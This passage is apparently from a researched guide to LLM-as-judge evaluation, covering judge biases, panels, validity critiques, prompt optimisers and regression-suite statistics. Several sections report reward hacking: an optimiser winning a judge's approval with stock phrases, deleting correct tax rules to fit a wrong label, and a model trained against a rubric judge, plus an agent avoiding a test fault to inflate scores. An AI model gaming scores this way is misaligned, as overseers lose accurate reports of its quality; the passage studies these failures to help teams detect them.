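*Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Pombal, Rei and Martins, 2026) tests judges on requirements that code can check, such as "no commas", so it is certain which outputs failed. The study compared how often each judge wrongly passed its own failed outputs with how often it wrongly passed those of unrelated models. On instruction-following tasks, 11 of 12 judges were more lenient towards their own outputs, though the difference was statistically clear for only two. On programming tasks, GPT-5 was 20 times as likely to pass its own failed outputs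 as those of unrelated models. That ratio compares small numbers, since GPT-5 was right on 97% of verdicts overall.

A judge that got a question wrong may pick its own answer because it can't tell that the answer is wrong, rather than because it is biased towards itself. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, control for this by replacing the judge's wrong answer with another model's wrong answer to the same question. On a multiple-choice test, Qwen 2.5 72B gave its own wrong answers an average vote probability of 62%, 19 points more than it gave other models' wrong answers. For Llama 3.1 8B, the figures were 35.5% and 0.3 points, so almost all of its apparent self-preference came from failing to recognise wrong answers. Across all the experiments, the control removed about 90% of the apparent self-preference.

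This is the most convincing design, though it was tested mostly on older judge models, and larger ones tended to keep more of their bias. It also requires a way to tell which answers are wrong, and many products don't have one. A product team can more easily copy the method of Ansari and colleagues, in which judges from several families grade the same outputs, and check whether the judge from the same family as the product's model gives unusually high scores.

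When a team compares two prompts on the same model, a judge's favouritism probably raises both scores by similar amounts. It matters more when the team is choosing between models. On HealthBench, Pombal and colleagues found that GPT-5 scored its own answers about 4 points out of 100 higher than a panel of judges did, after allowing for GPT-5's general leniency.

### Wording and scale

A response option can affect a judge's verdicts even if the judge almost never chooses it. When Zarei and colleagues allowed judges to call two summaries equal, DeepSeek-V3.1 did so on only one of 2,400 pairs. But when the article came at the start of the prompt, adding this option raised the share of its verdicts that went to the first summary from 76% to 85%, and its flip rate from 53% to 70%.

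Ansari and colleagues removed the five scoring criteria from the judges' prompt for 100 questions. The judges still agreed with their earlier verdicts on 91.5% of pairs and chose the same top answer 87% of the time. They reproduced the full ranking of eight answers only 16% of the time, mostly because answers of similar quality swapped places. Self-preference hardly changed, so those criteria weren't the cause.

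The apparent direction of a judge's bias can reverse depending on whether it scores or ranks answers. GPT-5.6 Terra scored its own answers 0.75 points lower than the other judges did, on a scale from 0 to 5. In the same response, it ranked those answers 2.2 places higher than the others did. Terra may give low scores in general, but lower its own answers' scores by less.

Judges that grade one output at a time avoid bias from answer order, but the order of items in the rubric may still affect their scores. To test this, *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* (2026) rotates the list of possible scores so that each one appears equally often in every position. It rotates the criteria in the same way when a prompt contains several. A team could start with a simpler test by listing "fail" before "pass" and rerunning the golden set.

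### Repeating the same call

Norman and colleagues measured repeatability by running 16 judges three to five times on the same items, at temperature zero and without reusing stored responses. Reusing stored verdicts, as Airbnb does, would have made the judges appear perfectly consistent. On a scale where 1 is perfect, reliability averaged 0.943 on MT-Bench and 0.911 on JudgeBench. In earlier studies they cite, judges repeated their verdicts more than 95% of the time at temperature zero but as little as 70% of the time at temperature 1.

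Qwen 3 8B was the most repeatable of the 16 judges, at 0.992, and also the most biased by answer order. Norman and colleagues therefore advise teams to check that net position bias is below 0.10 whenever reliability exceeds 0.95. That limit is generous, because with a bias of 0.10 the first of two equally good answers wins 60% of the time. A team that always puts its new version first could easily mistake this for an improvement.

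### What the remedies fix and cost

Asking the judge about each pair in both orders, and counting a win only if the verdicts agree, removes the advantage of position, but it doubles the number of calls and discards information. In Awuni and colleagues' experiment, the verdict reversed on 55% of pairs. These became ties, although the judge may have had a real preference on some of them. With many comparisons, a team can instead randomise the order and make one call per pair, which cancels the bias on average but leaves individual verdicts unreliable.

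Reference answers help a judge with errors it can't recognise on its own, as in the 2023 mathematics test. The 2024 results on planted errors also suggest this. However, someone has to write and update the references.

Giving each judge a single criterion makes its verdicts easier to interpret, but each criterion then needs its own call and calibration. Separate criteria don't remove position bias. When Zarei and colleagues asked about each criterion separately and required a winner, swapping the order of the answers changed the verdict more often in seven of eight settings. Pombal and colleagues found much less self-preference with yes-or-no criteria than with direct comparisons, and asking about all the criteria in one prompt did slightly better still.

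Using a judge from a different model family than the product's model removes the most obvious source of favouritism, and may have no drawback unless the best available judge belongs to the same family. Models from different companies can still be related if one was trained on the other's outputs. When an evaluation compares models from two families, the judge should ideally come from a third.

**Reasoning before the verdict.** This makes responses longer and slower. It cut GPT-4's failures on the mathematics test from 14 of 20 to 6, but Roytburg and colleagues found that it reduced self-preference in some models and increased it in others. Zarei and colleagues tested it against position bias, alone and together with the option of calling two summaries equal. These are the results for GPT-5-mini when the article followed the summaries:

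| Method | The two orders disagree | Same summary wins both times | Equal both times |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 49.9% | 50.1% | – |
| Equal option | 52.8% | 9.2% | 38.0% |
| Reasoning first | 34.5% | 65.5% | – |
| Both | 27.8% | 13.2% | 59.0% |

Zarei and colleagues recommend using both, which gave the lowest disagreement in all eight settings. But this judge found a consistent winner in only 13% of comparisons, down from 66% with reasoning alone. That is the right result if the summaries were equally good. A team that needs to choose between two versions may learn more from a judge that uses reasoning alone. The study had no human verdicts, so it could not determine which method was more accurate.

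### Why a panel can share its members' mistakes

A panel asks several models and takes the majority verdict. Suppose three judges are each wrong on 10% of outputs and their mistakes are independent. The majority is wrong only when at least two err together:

3 × 0.1² × 0.9 + 0.1³ = 0.028, or 2.8%.

Now suppose each judge is still wrong on 10% of outputs, but 8% are outputs that all three misjudge, such as confident replies with a false date. The panel is wrong on all of those, and independent mistakes on the rest add about 0.1%, for a total of 8.1%. Adding more judges with the same weakness can't bring the error below 8%. The judges' agreement would also make their wrong verdicts look reliable. A vote would not have corrected the three judges that counted reported teammate errors as hallucinations, because they all misread the task in the same way.

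Self-preference is easier to outvote because each model family favours different answers. Pombal and colleagues combined judges from five families and found less self-preference and equal or better accuracy, but some bias remained. The quality of the judges mattered more than their variety. Awuni and colleagues found that changing the make-up of their panel altered 18.5% of outcomes compared with a panel balanced across families. Their panel matched the human verdict on only 57% of the 266 comparisons where two annotators agreed, while always giving the most common answer would have matched 42%.

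A panel of five judges costs roughly five times as much as one, so it makes sense to first use a few expert labels to check whether the candidate judges fail on different outputs. Pombal and colleagues also found that self-preference fell when they dropped criteria on which judges often disagreed, so a panel can help a team find criteria that need rewriting.

### The case against relying on consistency

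Most of these experiments test whether a judge is consistent. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* argues that researchers have studied consistency far more than validity, and that people adopted LLM judges before anyone established what the judges measure. It questions four common assumptions: that judges can stand in for people, that they are capable evaluators, that they scale well and that they save money.

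Its criticism of the first assumption is the most relevant to product teams. Researchers usually validate a judge by showing that its scores correlate with human scores, but the human scores may be poor and the judge may be rating something different. In SummEval, the original annotators rated fluency from 1 to 5, defined as whether individual sentences were well written and grammatical, while looking at five summaries together. Later researchers compared those ratings with scores from LLM judges that were given other definitions of fluency, or none, and scales ranging from 1–3 to 1–100, so a correlation between the two sets of scores doesn't show that they measure the same thing.

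The paper also warns that plausible explanations can make a judge seem better than it is, since few researchers check whether an explanation reflects how the judge reached its verdict. Using judges to train models as well as test them can reward the judges' biases. The savings from using judges also don't account for harm to other people, including the annotators whose work the judges replace.

But the paper accepts that LLM judges can be valuable when properly implemented. A refund judge that catches most of the policy errors an expert catches in a shop's own replies can help the shop, even if it grades other kinds of writing badly. The critique is strongest against teams that rely on someone else's validation. Norman and colleagues' results support it there, since Llama 3.3 70B ranked 5th of 21 judges on MT-Bench but 20th on JudgeBench. Teams can answer that objection by checking the judge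 against their own expert on their own data, but this can't show that the expert applied the right standard.

### What LLJ Cards ask a team to write down

*LLJ Cards*, whose lead author also led the earlier critique, turns these concerns into 45 questions on five cards. Chehbouni and colleagues want teams to validate a judge again whenever they use it in a new context. For the refund judge, the cards might include entries like these:

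| Card | What the team records | Refund example |
|---|---|---|
| Context | The domain and its risks, the cases, the audience, and the evaluators' background | A wrong pass can cost the customer or the shop money |
| Evaluation criteria | What the team wants to measure, where the criteria came from and what they miss | "Follows the policy" doesn't cover whether the customer understands the reply |
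| Prototyping | Test data, the prompts and models tried, checks of validity and reliability, and when to stop revising | Random replies plus hard ones, such as two refunds in one message |
| Pipeline | Model version, access date, settings, full prompt, cost and scoring method | The judge sees the policy but not the customer's account history |
| Evaluation | Results against human labels, breakdowns, limitations, possible harms and plans for re-checking | Separate results for opened electronics |

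The prototyping card works like a pilot study, in which the team looks for problems in a small sample before paying to grade everything. Chehbouni and colleagues suggest starting with what a judge must not do, because people often find that easier to describe than ideal behaviour. They accept that moderate agreement may be enough if it matches the state of the art or suits the intended use. The second reason seems better, because a moderately accurate judge can choose replies for an expert to read but shouldn't approve refunds alone, even if no better judge exists.

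Chehbouni and colleagues drew the cards from existing research and illustrated them with examples from summarisation, safety and data labelling. They haven't tested whether filling in the cards helps teams build better judges. A small team may not have time for 45 questions, but it should at least record the exact model version and the full prompt, because nobody can repeat the validation without them.

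## Contract review: tuning prompts automatically against a judge

Carter and Husain revised their judge's prompt by hand. Some teams leave this to an optimiser, a program that rewrites a prompt, reruns the tests and keeps the new version if it scores better. Usually another LLM does the rewriting. Optimisers were still rare in 2025, when Pan and colleagues found that only 9% of the deployed agents in their survey used one. Optimisers make a judge's mistakes more harmful, because they change the product to fit those mistakes.

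*LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (Wahi, 2026) describes several months of running optimisers on prompts for contract review, compliance checks and code-quality ratings. Much of it is about scores that rose for the wrong reasons.

### One reviewer's record, three tests

Wahi used ten test suites, nine for contracts and compliance and one for code quality. Seven of the nine each cover one kind of compliance problem, such as inconsistent use of defined terms, and have 9 to 19 cases. Their labels come from contract reviewers' everyday work. For each clause, a reviewer decided whether it broke the rules, flagged the offending text and wrote down the reason. Each part became a separate test:

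| Part of the record | Question | Scored by |
|---|---|---|
| Decision | Does the model's yes or no match the reviewer's? | Code |
| Flagged text | Does the model quote enough of the same words? | Code |
| Written reason | Does the model's explanation mean the same thing? | LLM judge |

In the other two suites, with 47 and 100 cases, an LLM judge checks free-form output against a written statement of what it should contain.

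The test for flagged text divides the number of words that the two passages share by the number of different words in either. If A is the model's quotation and B is the reviewer's, the model passes when

|A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B| ≥ 0.50.

Suppose a reviewer flags this sentence because the term is longer than the company allows: "Unless both parties agree otherwise in writing before signature of this contract, the initial term is thirty-six months and renews automatically." The model quotes only "the initial term is thirty-six months and renews automatically". That quote contains 9 of the sentence's 21 distinct words, so the overlap is 0.43 and the model fails, although it found exactly the forbidden part. If it had quoted only the first 15 words, ending at "the initial term", it would have passed with 0.71 without including the length or the renewal.

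Wahi reports that human reviewers also shorten quotations like this. An optimiser could raise the score by adding an instruction to quote whole sentences, which wouldn't make the model any better at reviewing contracts. It would be fairer to have the reviewer mark the few words a quotation must contain, here "thirty-six months" and "renews automatically".

The LLM judge was also too rigid. In one case, the model and the reviewer both flagged a revenue target in a services agreement. The reviewer thought it belonged in a different type of contract, while the model's explanation was that the contractor couldn't control it. The judge failed the model because its explanation lacked an expected phrase. In another case, a clause had both an illegal 36-month term and a stray semicolon. The model flagged the term but not the semicolon, so the judge failed its answer.

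The optimiser raised the pass rate for written reasons from 23.1% to 80.0% by having the model begin each explanation with stock phrases that the judge favoured. The model got no better at finding violations. A single score combining all three tests would probably have made this look like real progress.

### How a wrong label removed correct rules

A program had converted the reviewers' feedback into labels by looking for a particular piece of text in each record. If the text was missing, the program labelled the clause compliant, even when the reviewer's comment said that it broke the rules. One of the affected records concerned an agreement without the tax clauses that its jurisdiction requires. The error then spread:

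1. The program labelled the agreement compliant.
2. The model correctly reported that the tax clauses were missing.
3. The judge compared this answer with the label and counted a false alarm.
4. The optimiser treated the false alarm as the fault to fix, and deleted the tax rules from the model's prompt.
5. The new prompt agreed with the wrong label, so its score rose although it was worse at the task.

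In a suite of 17 cases, each label accounts for about six points of the score. Deleting the tax rules to match one wrong label raises the score by six points if no other case depends on them, but lowers it if two correctly labelled cases do. A rule with only one test case is therefore the most vulnerable to a wrong label.

The reviewer's comment contradicted the label, so a search for records whose decision and reason conflict would probably have found the error. The conversion program should also have stopped when the text was missing instead of assuming the clause was compliant.

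Wrong labels seem to do less harm when a model only sees them as examples in its prompt than when an optimiser tunes the prompt against them. In *Rules of Thumb for Decision Models* (2026), giving 10% of the examples a plausible wrong label lowered accuracy by 1.8 points, but accuracy was still 8.1 points higher than with no examples. With 30% mislabelled, that advantage almost disappeared. A few bad examples in a prompt are surrounded by good ones, whereas an optimiser can rewrite the prompt around a single bad label.

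### Scoring code that rewards unreadable output

In an early prototype, Wahi also used an optimiser to try to bring an LLM judge's 1-to-5 ratings of code closer to experts' ratings. The measure of success was mean absolute error, the average distance between the two.

The optimiser replaced the judge's rubric with a placeholder. With nothing to grade against, the judge wrote prose without the rating fields the scoring code needed. The code caught the resulting errors and silently recorded a 3 for every quality. The judge's original ratings had been mostly 4s and 5s, and a constant 3 was closer to the experts' ratings on average, so the measured error fell from 0.96 to 0.92. The optimiser therefore kept the broken prompt until a person noticed it in an audit.

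The same figures show that the original judge did worse than giving everything a 3. Before starting, a team can check for this by comparing the judge's error with the error of a constant rating.

Scoring code can also punish good output. After another edit, a model returned correct findings as a list, but the code expected a different structure and crashed. Other researchers have found similar faults:

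- In *No Usable Linear "Capitulation Direction" in Two Small LLMs* (2026), a very small model appeared to answer every trivia question correctly at first. The scoring code had been searching the judge's replies for "CORRECT", which is also part of "INCORRECT". An impossible set of verdicts, with 190 correct and none incorrect, exposed the bug.
- *Four Ledgers, Not One Score* (2026), on judges in biomedicine, describes code that returned a perfect 1.0 for precision or recall when there was nothing to count.

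Han and Kim (2026), in *Do Prompt Optimizers Break Requirements They Are Not Scored On?*, nearly drew a false conclusion because of such a fault. They ran three optimisers, scored only on accuracy, on prompts that also contained other requirements, such as citing sources. On questions that need facts from several passages, the optimised prompts appeared to break the citation rule 11 to 42 percentage points more often. But these prompts also made the model reason before answering, and a 200-token limit cut off 14% to 47% of the replies before any answer appeared. The scoring code counted each of those replies as breaking every requirement.

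With a limit of 1,024 tokens, no reply was cut off and the losses almost disappeared. The optimiser that was least accurate under the short limit became the most accurate, so a team using the first results would have chosen the wrong one. Recording unreadable replies separately, instead of giving them a default score, would make faults like this one and Wahi's much easier to notice.

### Tidy code and six rounds of rubric changes

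Wahi's code judge was lenient towards code that looked tidy. One program kept taking memory without releasing it, which would eventually make it crash. The judge praised its conventional style and rated its robustness 4 out of 5, while the expert gave it 1. Another program hid every error and had passwords written into the code. The judge rated it 4 and called the error handling defensive.

In a follow-up, *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026), Wahi points out that leniency doesn't mislead an optimiser if it adds the same amount to every score, because the ranking stays the same. Here, though, the judge gave extra credit for a tidy appearance, so an optimiser that used it to improve code could raise the score by making faulty code look neater.

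Wahi tried to repair the judge in six rounds on 54 software repositories. The exact matches below are calculated from the published percentages.

| Round | Change to the judge's prompt | Exact matches | Mean absolute error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Original rubric | 25 of 54 | 0.67 |
| 2 | Stricter definitions, to reduce leniency | 24 | 0.69 |
| 3 | Limits on the rating for memory leaks | 25 | 0.69 |
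| 4 | Steps for checking its reasoning | 24 | 0.65 |
| 5 | Limits on the rating for a second kind of leak | 23 | 0.72 |
| 6 | Reasons before the rating, with the same rubric | 28 | 0.57 |

The rubric changes in rounds 2 to 5 never produced more than 25 matches. Wahi then kept the rubric unchanged and had the judge write its reasons before its rating instead of after. This produced five more matches than round 5, but only three more than the original prompt.

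Wahi found that repeating an unchanged test usually moved the result by one case at most, so a gain of five matches is encouraging. But even if the match changed in only those five repositories, all five would change in the same direction by chance about one time in 16. If the judge gained more than five matches and lost some others, the evidence is weaker. The fall in average error does support the change.

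The labels are also a problem, because senior engineers rated only 15 of the 54 repositories. The other 39 labels came from a model that Wahi had calibrated until its ratings were within 0.3 of the engineers' on average. If that model also overrates tidy code, comparing its ratings with the judge's won't reveal the bias.

The final prompt matched the ratings for 12 of the 15 repositories used to tune it (80%), which leaves 16 matches among the other 39 (41%). Wahi attributes the gap to overfitting. That is likely, but the labels for those 39 repositories also came from a different source, so the comparison can't separate the two causes.

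*From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) found evidence against putting reasons first. It tested two small judges on yes-or-no criteria for medical and scientific answers, using the majority verdict of three stronger models as the correct label. Giving the verdict first produced the highest accuracy in five of eight settings. But it also made the judges accept more bad answers than giving reasons first, so it could be a poor choice for an already lenient judge. The best order probably depends on the judge and the task, and a team can test both on its golden set in an afternoon.

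Rewriting a rubric can still work, despite Wahi's plateau. Automatic tuning raised one evaluator's accuracy from 58% to 73% in *Building Customer Support AI Agents at 100M-User Scale* (2026).

### What an edit has to pass

Wahi responded to these failures with a system called PROCTOR. One model diagnoses failures, a second drafts an edit to the prompt and a third reviews it, but none of them can apply it. A coordinating agent does that, in this order:

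1. Code checks the edit. It normally rejects more than one new example or two changed instructions. It also rejects instructions to use outside tools and any change to the output format.
2. The model reviewer decides whether the edit is general, well organised, concise and possible to follow.
3. The coordinator applies the edit and reruns the training cases. It keeps the edit only if the pass rate doesn't fall.

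In symbols, let S be the current prompt and p the edit. M(p) is 1 if the edit passes the mechanical checks, T(p) is 1 if the reviewer approves it, and R is the measured pass rate. The system keeps the edit only if

M(p) = 1, T(p) = 1 and R(S + p) ≥ R(S).

The reviewer can't override the code. The order also saves money because the mechanical checks cost almost nothing. In one run on 100 cases, the three models used about 15,000 tokens, while running the tests used about 45 million.

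The reviewer's hardest job is to distinguish a real rule from a memorised answer. A 12-month limit on contract terms is sound if it comes from company policy, but suspect if the optimiser inferred it from three failed cases that happened to exceed 12 months. The wording may be identical, so the reviewer has to ask whether the rule would still be right for an entirely new set of test cases.

In about 50 rounds of editing, the system recorded 13 rejections or reversals. In six cases, the reviewer had approved an edit that then lowered the pass rate, once from 88.9% to 33.3%. Reading an edit is evidently a poor way to predict its effect. Two more edits added too many examples, partly because the optimiser's instructions allowed three while the code allowed one. The total also includes the placeholder rubric, although Wahi writes elsewhere that only a human audit caught it. These figures don't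 show how many harmful edits got through.

The third step also relies on the labels and judges that caused the problem. Deleting the tax rules was a small edit that raised the pass rate, so only the model reviewer could have stopped it. The stock phrases would also raise the pass rate.

### Held-out cases and lucky edits

PROCTOR holds out some cases before the first edit and never shows them to the models. It uses only their overall pass rate, and gives a warning if the pass rate rises on the training cases but not on the held-out ones. This can reveal a prompt that has memorised its training cases, but not a faulty judge, because phrases that exploit the judge's faults will work on held-out cases too.

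Wahi doesn't hold out cases from suites with fewer than 20, so none of the seven compliance suites has a held-out set. On the largest suite, the pass rate rose by 11.1 points on the 81 training cases and 10.5 points on the 19 held-out ones. Wahi considers this the only result that supports a claim about new cases, but the held-out gain amounts to only two contracts.

Small suites also let harmful edits through by luck. If an edit breaks one contract in 20 and fixes none, a suite of 17 cases has a 42% chance (0.95¹⁷) of containing none of the broken contracts. With 81 cases, the chance is under 2%. *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement with Statistical Guarantees* (2026) adds that the risk grows when an optimiser keeps reusing the same cases.

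*TAME* (2026) measured this effect. When an optimiser chose among prompts using 10 validation items per category, the score overstated the chosen prompt's gain by 0.068. Hiding those items from the model that wrote the prompts reduced the overstatement only to 0.046, because choosing the best of many prompts on a small set favours those that score well by chance. With 40 items per category, the overstatement was about 0.01 and indistinguishable from zero.

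A stricter rule, like the one in *SAGE* (2026), could help. *SAGE* counts the cases an edit fixes and the cases it breaks, then tests whether the difference could be due to chance. At the usual 5% level, an edit that breaks nothing still needs at least five fixes to pass, even if the test looks only for improvement. On a suite of 17 cases, most edits that help would fail the test, so a team should probably collect more cases first.

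A strict rule for accepting prompts doesn't help if the scores are faulty. Han and Kim tried rejecting any edited prompt with a net increase in violations of any requirement. On the questions with cut-off replies, the rule rejected all 21 candidates and lost the whole gain in accuracy. In three of nine runs, even the original prompt failed when they retested it.

### Other experiments with imperfect scores

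Wahi's report has a single author and describes internal systems that outsiders can't inspect. All the models came from one family, most suites had fewer than 20 cases, and each pass rate came from a single run. The incidents show that these failures can happen, but not how often. Wahi also didn't compare PROCTOR with a simpler optimiser, so the report can't show which safeguards are worth having. Some runs scored well without doing the task, and Wahi now plants a case that no honest answer can pass, so that a perfect score triggers an audit.

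Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) provide more controlled evidence in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*. They trained a small model to earn high rubric scores from an LLM judge, which changes the model itself instead of its prompt. At regular intervals, three stronger models rechecked the criteria that the judge had newly marked as met. With GPT-4o-mini as the judge on medical questions, the share of these criteria that all three models rejected rose from 39% to 65% during training. With the stronger judge GPT-OSS-120B, it stayed between 15% and 21%. In about a third of the wrong verdicts, the criterion had several requirements and the answer met only some of them, which is another reason to split such criteria.

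A better judge didn't make up for an incomplete rubric, though. Judges that used the rubric rated the trained model's answers higher than the original model's, but judges without it did the opposite. The trained model's answers covered more points but were less accurate and less relevant.

Choosing among existing prompts seems less risky. *LLM Prompt Duel Optimizer* (2025) had a judge compare the outputs of 20 prompts, and also simulated a judge that always chose the more accurate prompt. The simulated judge found the best prompt by the fourth round. With the real judge, the chosen prompt reached about second place on two tasks but stayed between sixth and eighth on a geometry task. Claude Sonnet 4.5, used as the judge, did almost as well as the simulated judge on two of the three tasks.

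Some evidence also supports limiting a judge's authority. In *When the Judge Should Not Decide* (2026), a judge that freely picked one of four answers was right on 3 of 30 questions, while a majority vote was right on 6. When the judge could override the default choice only under fixed conditions, the combination was right on 8. With only 30 questions, these results are suggestive at best.

In *Prompt Optimization Makes Reward Hacking Legible*, Biddulph and Carroll (2026) ran an optimiser on three tasks with deliberately flawed scores. The scores generally rose while true quality fell. In most experiments they told the optimiser to look for such flaws, so the results don't show how often it would find them without being told to look. But the resulting prompts usually described the unwanted behaviour in plain language, and removing those instructions brought true quality back up. A lawyer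 comparing the old and new contract prompts could have seen that the tax rules were gone. A few of Biddulph and Carroll's prompts caused the unwanted behaviour only indirectly, so reading the prompt isn't a complete safeguard.

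## Regression suites when prompts and requirements change

People who edit prompts by hand can also do unnoticed damage, because an instruction that improves one kind of reply may spoil another. Commey (2026), in *When "Better" Prompts Hurt*, tested this with two small open models, Llama 3 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B, on three suites of 30 cases each:

- Extraction: the model turns text such as an invoice into JSON, with nothing before or after it.
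- Document questions: the model answers from supplied sources and cites them.
- Instructions: the model obeys a format rule, such as a number of bullet points, or refuses a request.

Code did all the grading, and a case passed only if it passed every check. Commey started with prompts written for each task and compared them with four variants. One added a short line about following instructions, and another added generic rules to the user's message. A third used a full "improved" system prompt, with rules such as returning only what the user asked for. The last gave general advice but told the model to keep each task's own format and source rules. These are the passes out of 30:

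| Model and suite | Original | Short line | Generic rules | Full prompt | Careful advice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3, extraction | 0 | 0 | 2 | 28 | 29 |
| Llama 3, document questions | 19 | 19 | 22 | 16 | 16 |
| Llama 3, instructions | 20 | 20 | 20 | 24 | 24 |
| Qwen 2.5, extraction | 4 | 4 | 22 | 30 | 25 |
| Qwen 2.5, document questions | 26 | 24 | 9 | 16 | 21 |
| Qwen 2.5, instructions | 20 | 20 | 17 | 19 | 23 |

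With the generic rules, Qwen gained 18 passes on extraction and lost 17 on document questions. Its total across the 90 cases fell only from 50 to 48, so a team watching only the total would have seen almost no change. The full prompt raised Qwen's total to 65, but Qwen still lost ten passes on document questions.

A common remedy, according to *CASPER* (2026), is to divide the suite into slices and reject a change if any slice's score falls below its score on the previous version. With many slices, this rule needs some tolerance, because at least one score will often fall by chance.

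Extraction improved because the full prompt mostly stopped the models from wrapping the JSON in formatting marks or adding a comment, as they often did with the original prompt. The losses on document questions are harder to explain. An earlier version of the paper attributed them to pressure to be helpful, which could lead a model to add claims that its sources don't support. But the code only checked for citation marks and expected words, so it can't confirm that. Even the careful advice, written to avoid conflicts with the task, scored below the original prompt on document questions with both models.

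Commey wrote the prompts, tests and checks alone, generated many of the cases from templates, and ran each case once per prompt. The experiment shows that a sensible-looking edit can do harm, but not how often this happens in real products.

### A minimum suite

Commey also proposes a "minimum viable evaluation suite" with three tiers. Each tier links the failures a team wants to catch to the material the team must keep and evidence that the tests work.

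| Tier | Failures | What the team keeps | Evidence that the tests work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any LLM product | Broken formats, damage from prompt edits, bad refusals, gaps between tests and real use | Test cases, prompt and model versions, automated checks, a sample graded by people | Confidence intervals for pass rates, a human audit of the checks |
| Products that search documents | Missed documents, unsupported claims, missing or wrong citations | The right source for each question, search logs, unanswerable questions | How often the search finds the right source, an audit of whether citations support the claims |
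| Agents | Misused tools, invalid sequences of steps, unsafe actions, poor recovery from errors | Traces, tool logs, approval records | Success rates for each tool, review of traces, replays of failures |

Commey's own document questions fall short of the second tier, because nobody audited the citations. The paper also doesn't test whether teams that use the suite release fewer faults. Still, when a requirement changes, the links between failures and tests help the team find the affected tests.

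The earlier version recommends 50 to 200 cases, few enough to run after every change but enough to detect regressions "with statistical confidence". Fifty cases can detect only large regressions with that confidence.

### What 50 cases can tell

Suppose a refund assistant passes 40 of 50 cases with its old prompt and 42 with a new one. Since both prompts answered the same cases, the team can compare them case by case:

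| | New prompt passes | New prompt fails |
|---|---|---|
| Old prompt passes | 37 | 3 |
| Old prompt fails | 5 | 5 |

The new prompt fixed five cases and broke three. McNemar's test, the standard test for paired results like these, ignores the 42 cases on which the prompts agree. If the new prompt were no better or worse, each of the eight changed cases would be equally likely to be a fix or a break, like a coin toss. The exact p-value is the chance of a split at least as uneven as five to three, in either direction:

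p = 2 × (1 + 8 + 28 + 56) / 2⁸ = 186/256 = 0.73

The numbers in brackets count the ways to get zero, one, two or three breaks among eight changed cases. A split at least this uneven would happen by chance nearly three times in four, so the team hasn't shown that the new prompt is better. It also hasn't shown that the prompts are equally good, because the 95% confidence interval for the change runs from a loss of about 7 points to a gain of about 15.

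The statistical significance of a change can depend more on the balance of fixes and breaks than on the size of the suite. In an example from *Repairing LLM-Generated Specifications with Deterministic Diagnosis* (2026), a new method fixes eight cases and breaks one in a suite of 20, which gives p = 0.04. *Policies Permitting LLM Use for Polishing Peer Reviews Are Currently Not Enforceable* (2026) uses an exact test when fewer than 25 cases change and an approximation otherwise.

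Commey publishes only totals, but they are enough to put limits on the p-values. Qwen originally failed four document questions, so the generic rules can have fixed at most four and broken at most 21. Even with that split, the p-value is below 0.001, so the fall from 26 to 9 is very unlikely to be luck. Llama 3's fall from 19 to 16 is much weaker evidence, since the p-value would be 0.25 even if the new prompt broke three cases and fixed none. In the earlier version, Llama 3's headline losses, from 100% to 90% on extraction and from 93.3% to 80% on document questions, were each a net loss of two cases.

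To plan a suite, let f be the share of cases the team expects a change to fix and b the share it expects the change to break. For an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% level, the suite needs about

7.85 × [f + b − (f − b)²] / (f − b)² cases.

If the new prompt really fixes 10% of cases and breaks 6%, as in the example, the formula gives about 780 cases. *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (Kotawala, 2026) uses a version of this formula. In that paper, telling a 60% pass rate from a 65% one takes 1,028 cases when both versions run on the same cases. If each version ran on different cases, it would take about 1,470 per version. Commey's rule of thumb of 400 to 600 cases per version for a five-point difference fits a product whose pass rate goes from 90% to 95%, but it is much too low for one going from 60% to 65%.

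Few product teams will write 780 cases, and early on they may not need to. Anthropic recommends starting with a small set because changes to a new product often have large effects. For a mature product, a small suite can catch serious regressions, but detecting small gains requires a larger suite or an A/B test.

Whatever the p-value, someone should read the three broken cases and the five fixes. The test gives a clumsy sentence the same weight as a refund to the wrong customer, and one such refund could be reason enough to reject the prompt. Fixes can also be misleading. Arize's *Tips from Anthropic on building agent evals you can trust* describes an Anthropic engineer who was about to report a large improvement in a newer model. The transcripts showed that the model had started limiting how many rows its database queries returned, which happened to avoid a fault in the testing software.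 Once the engineer repaired the fault, much of the improvement disappeared.

### Outputs that vary from run to run

The comparison above doesn't account for cases that may pass on one run and fail on the next. Suppose ten of the 50 cases pass half the time, whichever prompt the assistant uses. Two runs of the same prompt will then disagree on about five cases, so eight changed cases may be weak evidence that the new prompt made a difference. A team can measure this variation by running the old prompt twice before it tries the new one.

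Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, ran coding agents ten times on each of 500 programming tasks in 12 configurations, 60,000 runs in all. Within a configuration, the best and worst of the ten runs scored 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points apart. Setting the temperature to zero didn't remove the variation. However, Commey's earlier version reports identical outputs over 1,000 calls at temperature zero on one local machine, so the amount of variation depends on the setup. *Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026) cites Bjarnason and colleagues' estimate that detecting a two-point gain on those tasks takes about nine runs, and a one-point gain about 36.

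Repeated runs also show how reliable an agent is. One of the agents solved 34.4% of tasks on a single attempt and 52.9% at least once in five attempts (pass@5), but only 15.5% in all five (pass^5). For a refund assistant, the last figure matters most, because customers normally get one reply and can't pick the best of five.

However, repetition can't make up for having too few cases. Zhou, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*, split the variance of a score into two parts:

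variance = (B + W/R) / N

The uncertainty in a suite's pass rate comes from differences between cases and from variation between runs of the same case. Repeating each case reduces only the second, while adding cases reduces both. Zhou and colleagues ran 16 models five times on 99 programming problems, and about 80% of problems either passed all five runs or failed all five. Even unlimited repetition would have narrowed the confidence interval by only 14% for the median model. They therefore recommend two or three runs per case and spending the rest of the budget on new cases. They tested only one low temperature, so a product with more varied outputs might gain more from repetition.

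The two studies partly answer different questions. A team mostly needs more cases to estimate how an assistant will handle new customers, but it needs more runs of each case to find out whether an edit broke any of the 50 stored ones, because the choice of cases no longer adds uncertainty. If a case passes all five runs with the old prompt and none with the new one, the edit almost certainly broke it, while a drop from three passes to two is probably noise.

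If the team runs 50 cases five times, it should still treat them as 50 cases, not 250. Zhou and colleagues found that counting repeated runs as separate cases made intervals for new problems about half as wide as they should have been. It's safer to calculate each case's pass rate under both prompts and compare those 50 pairs.

### Cutting a refund window from 60 days to 30

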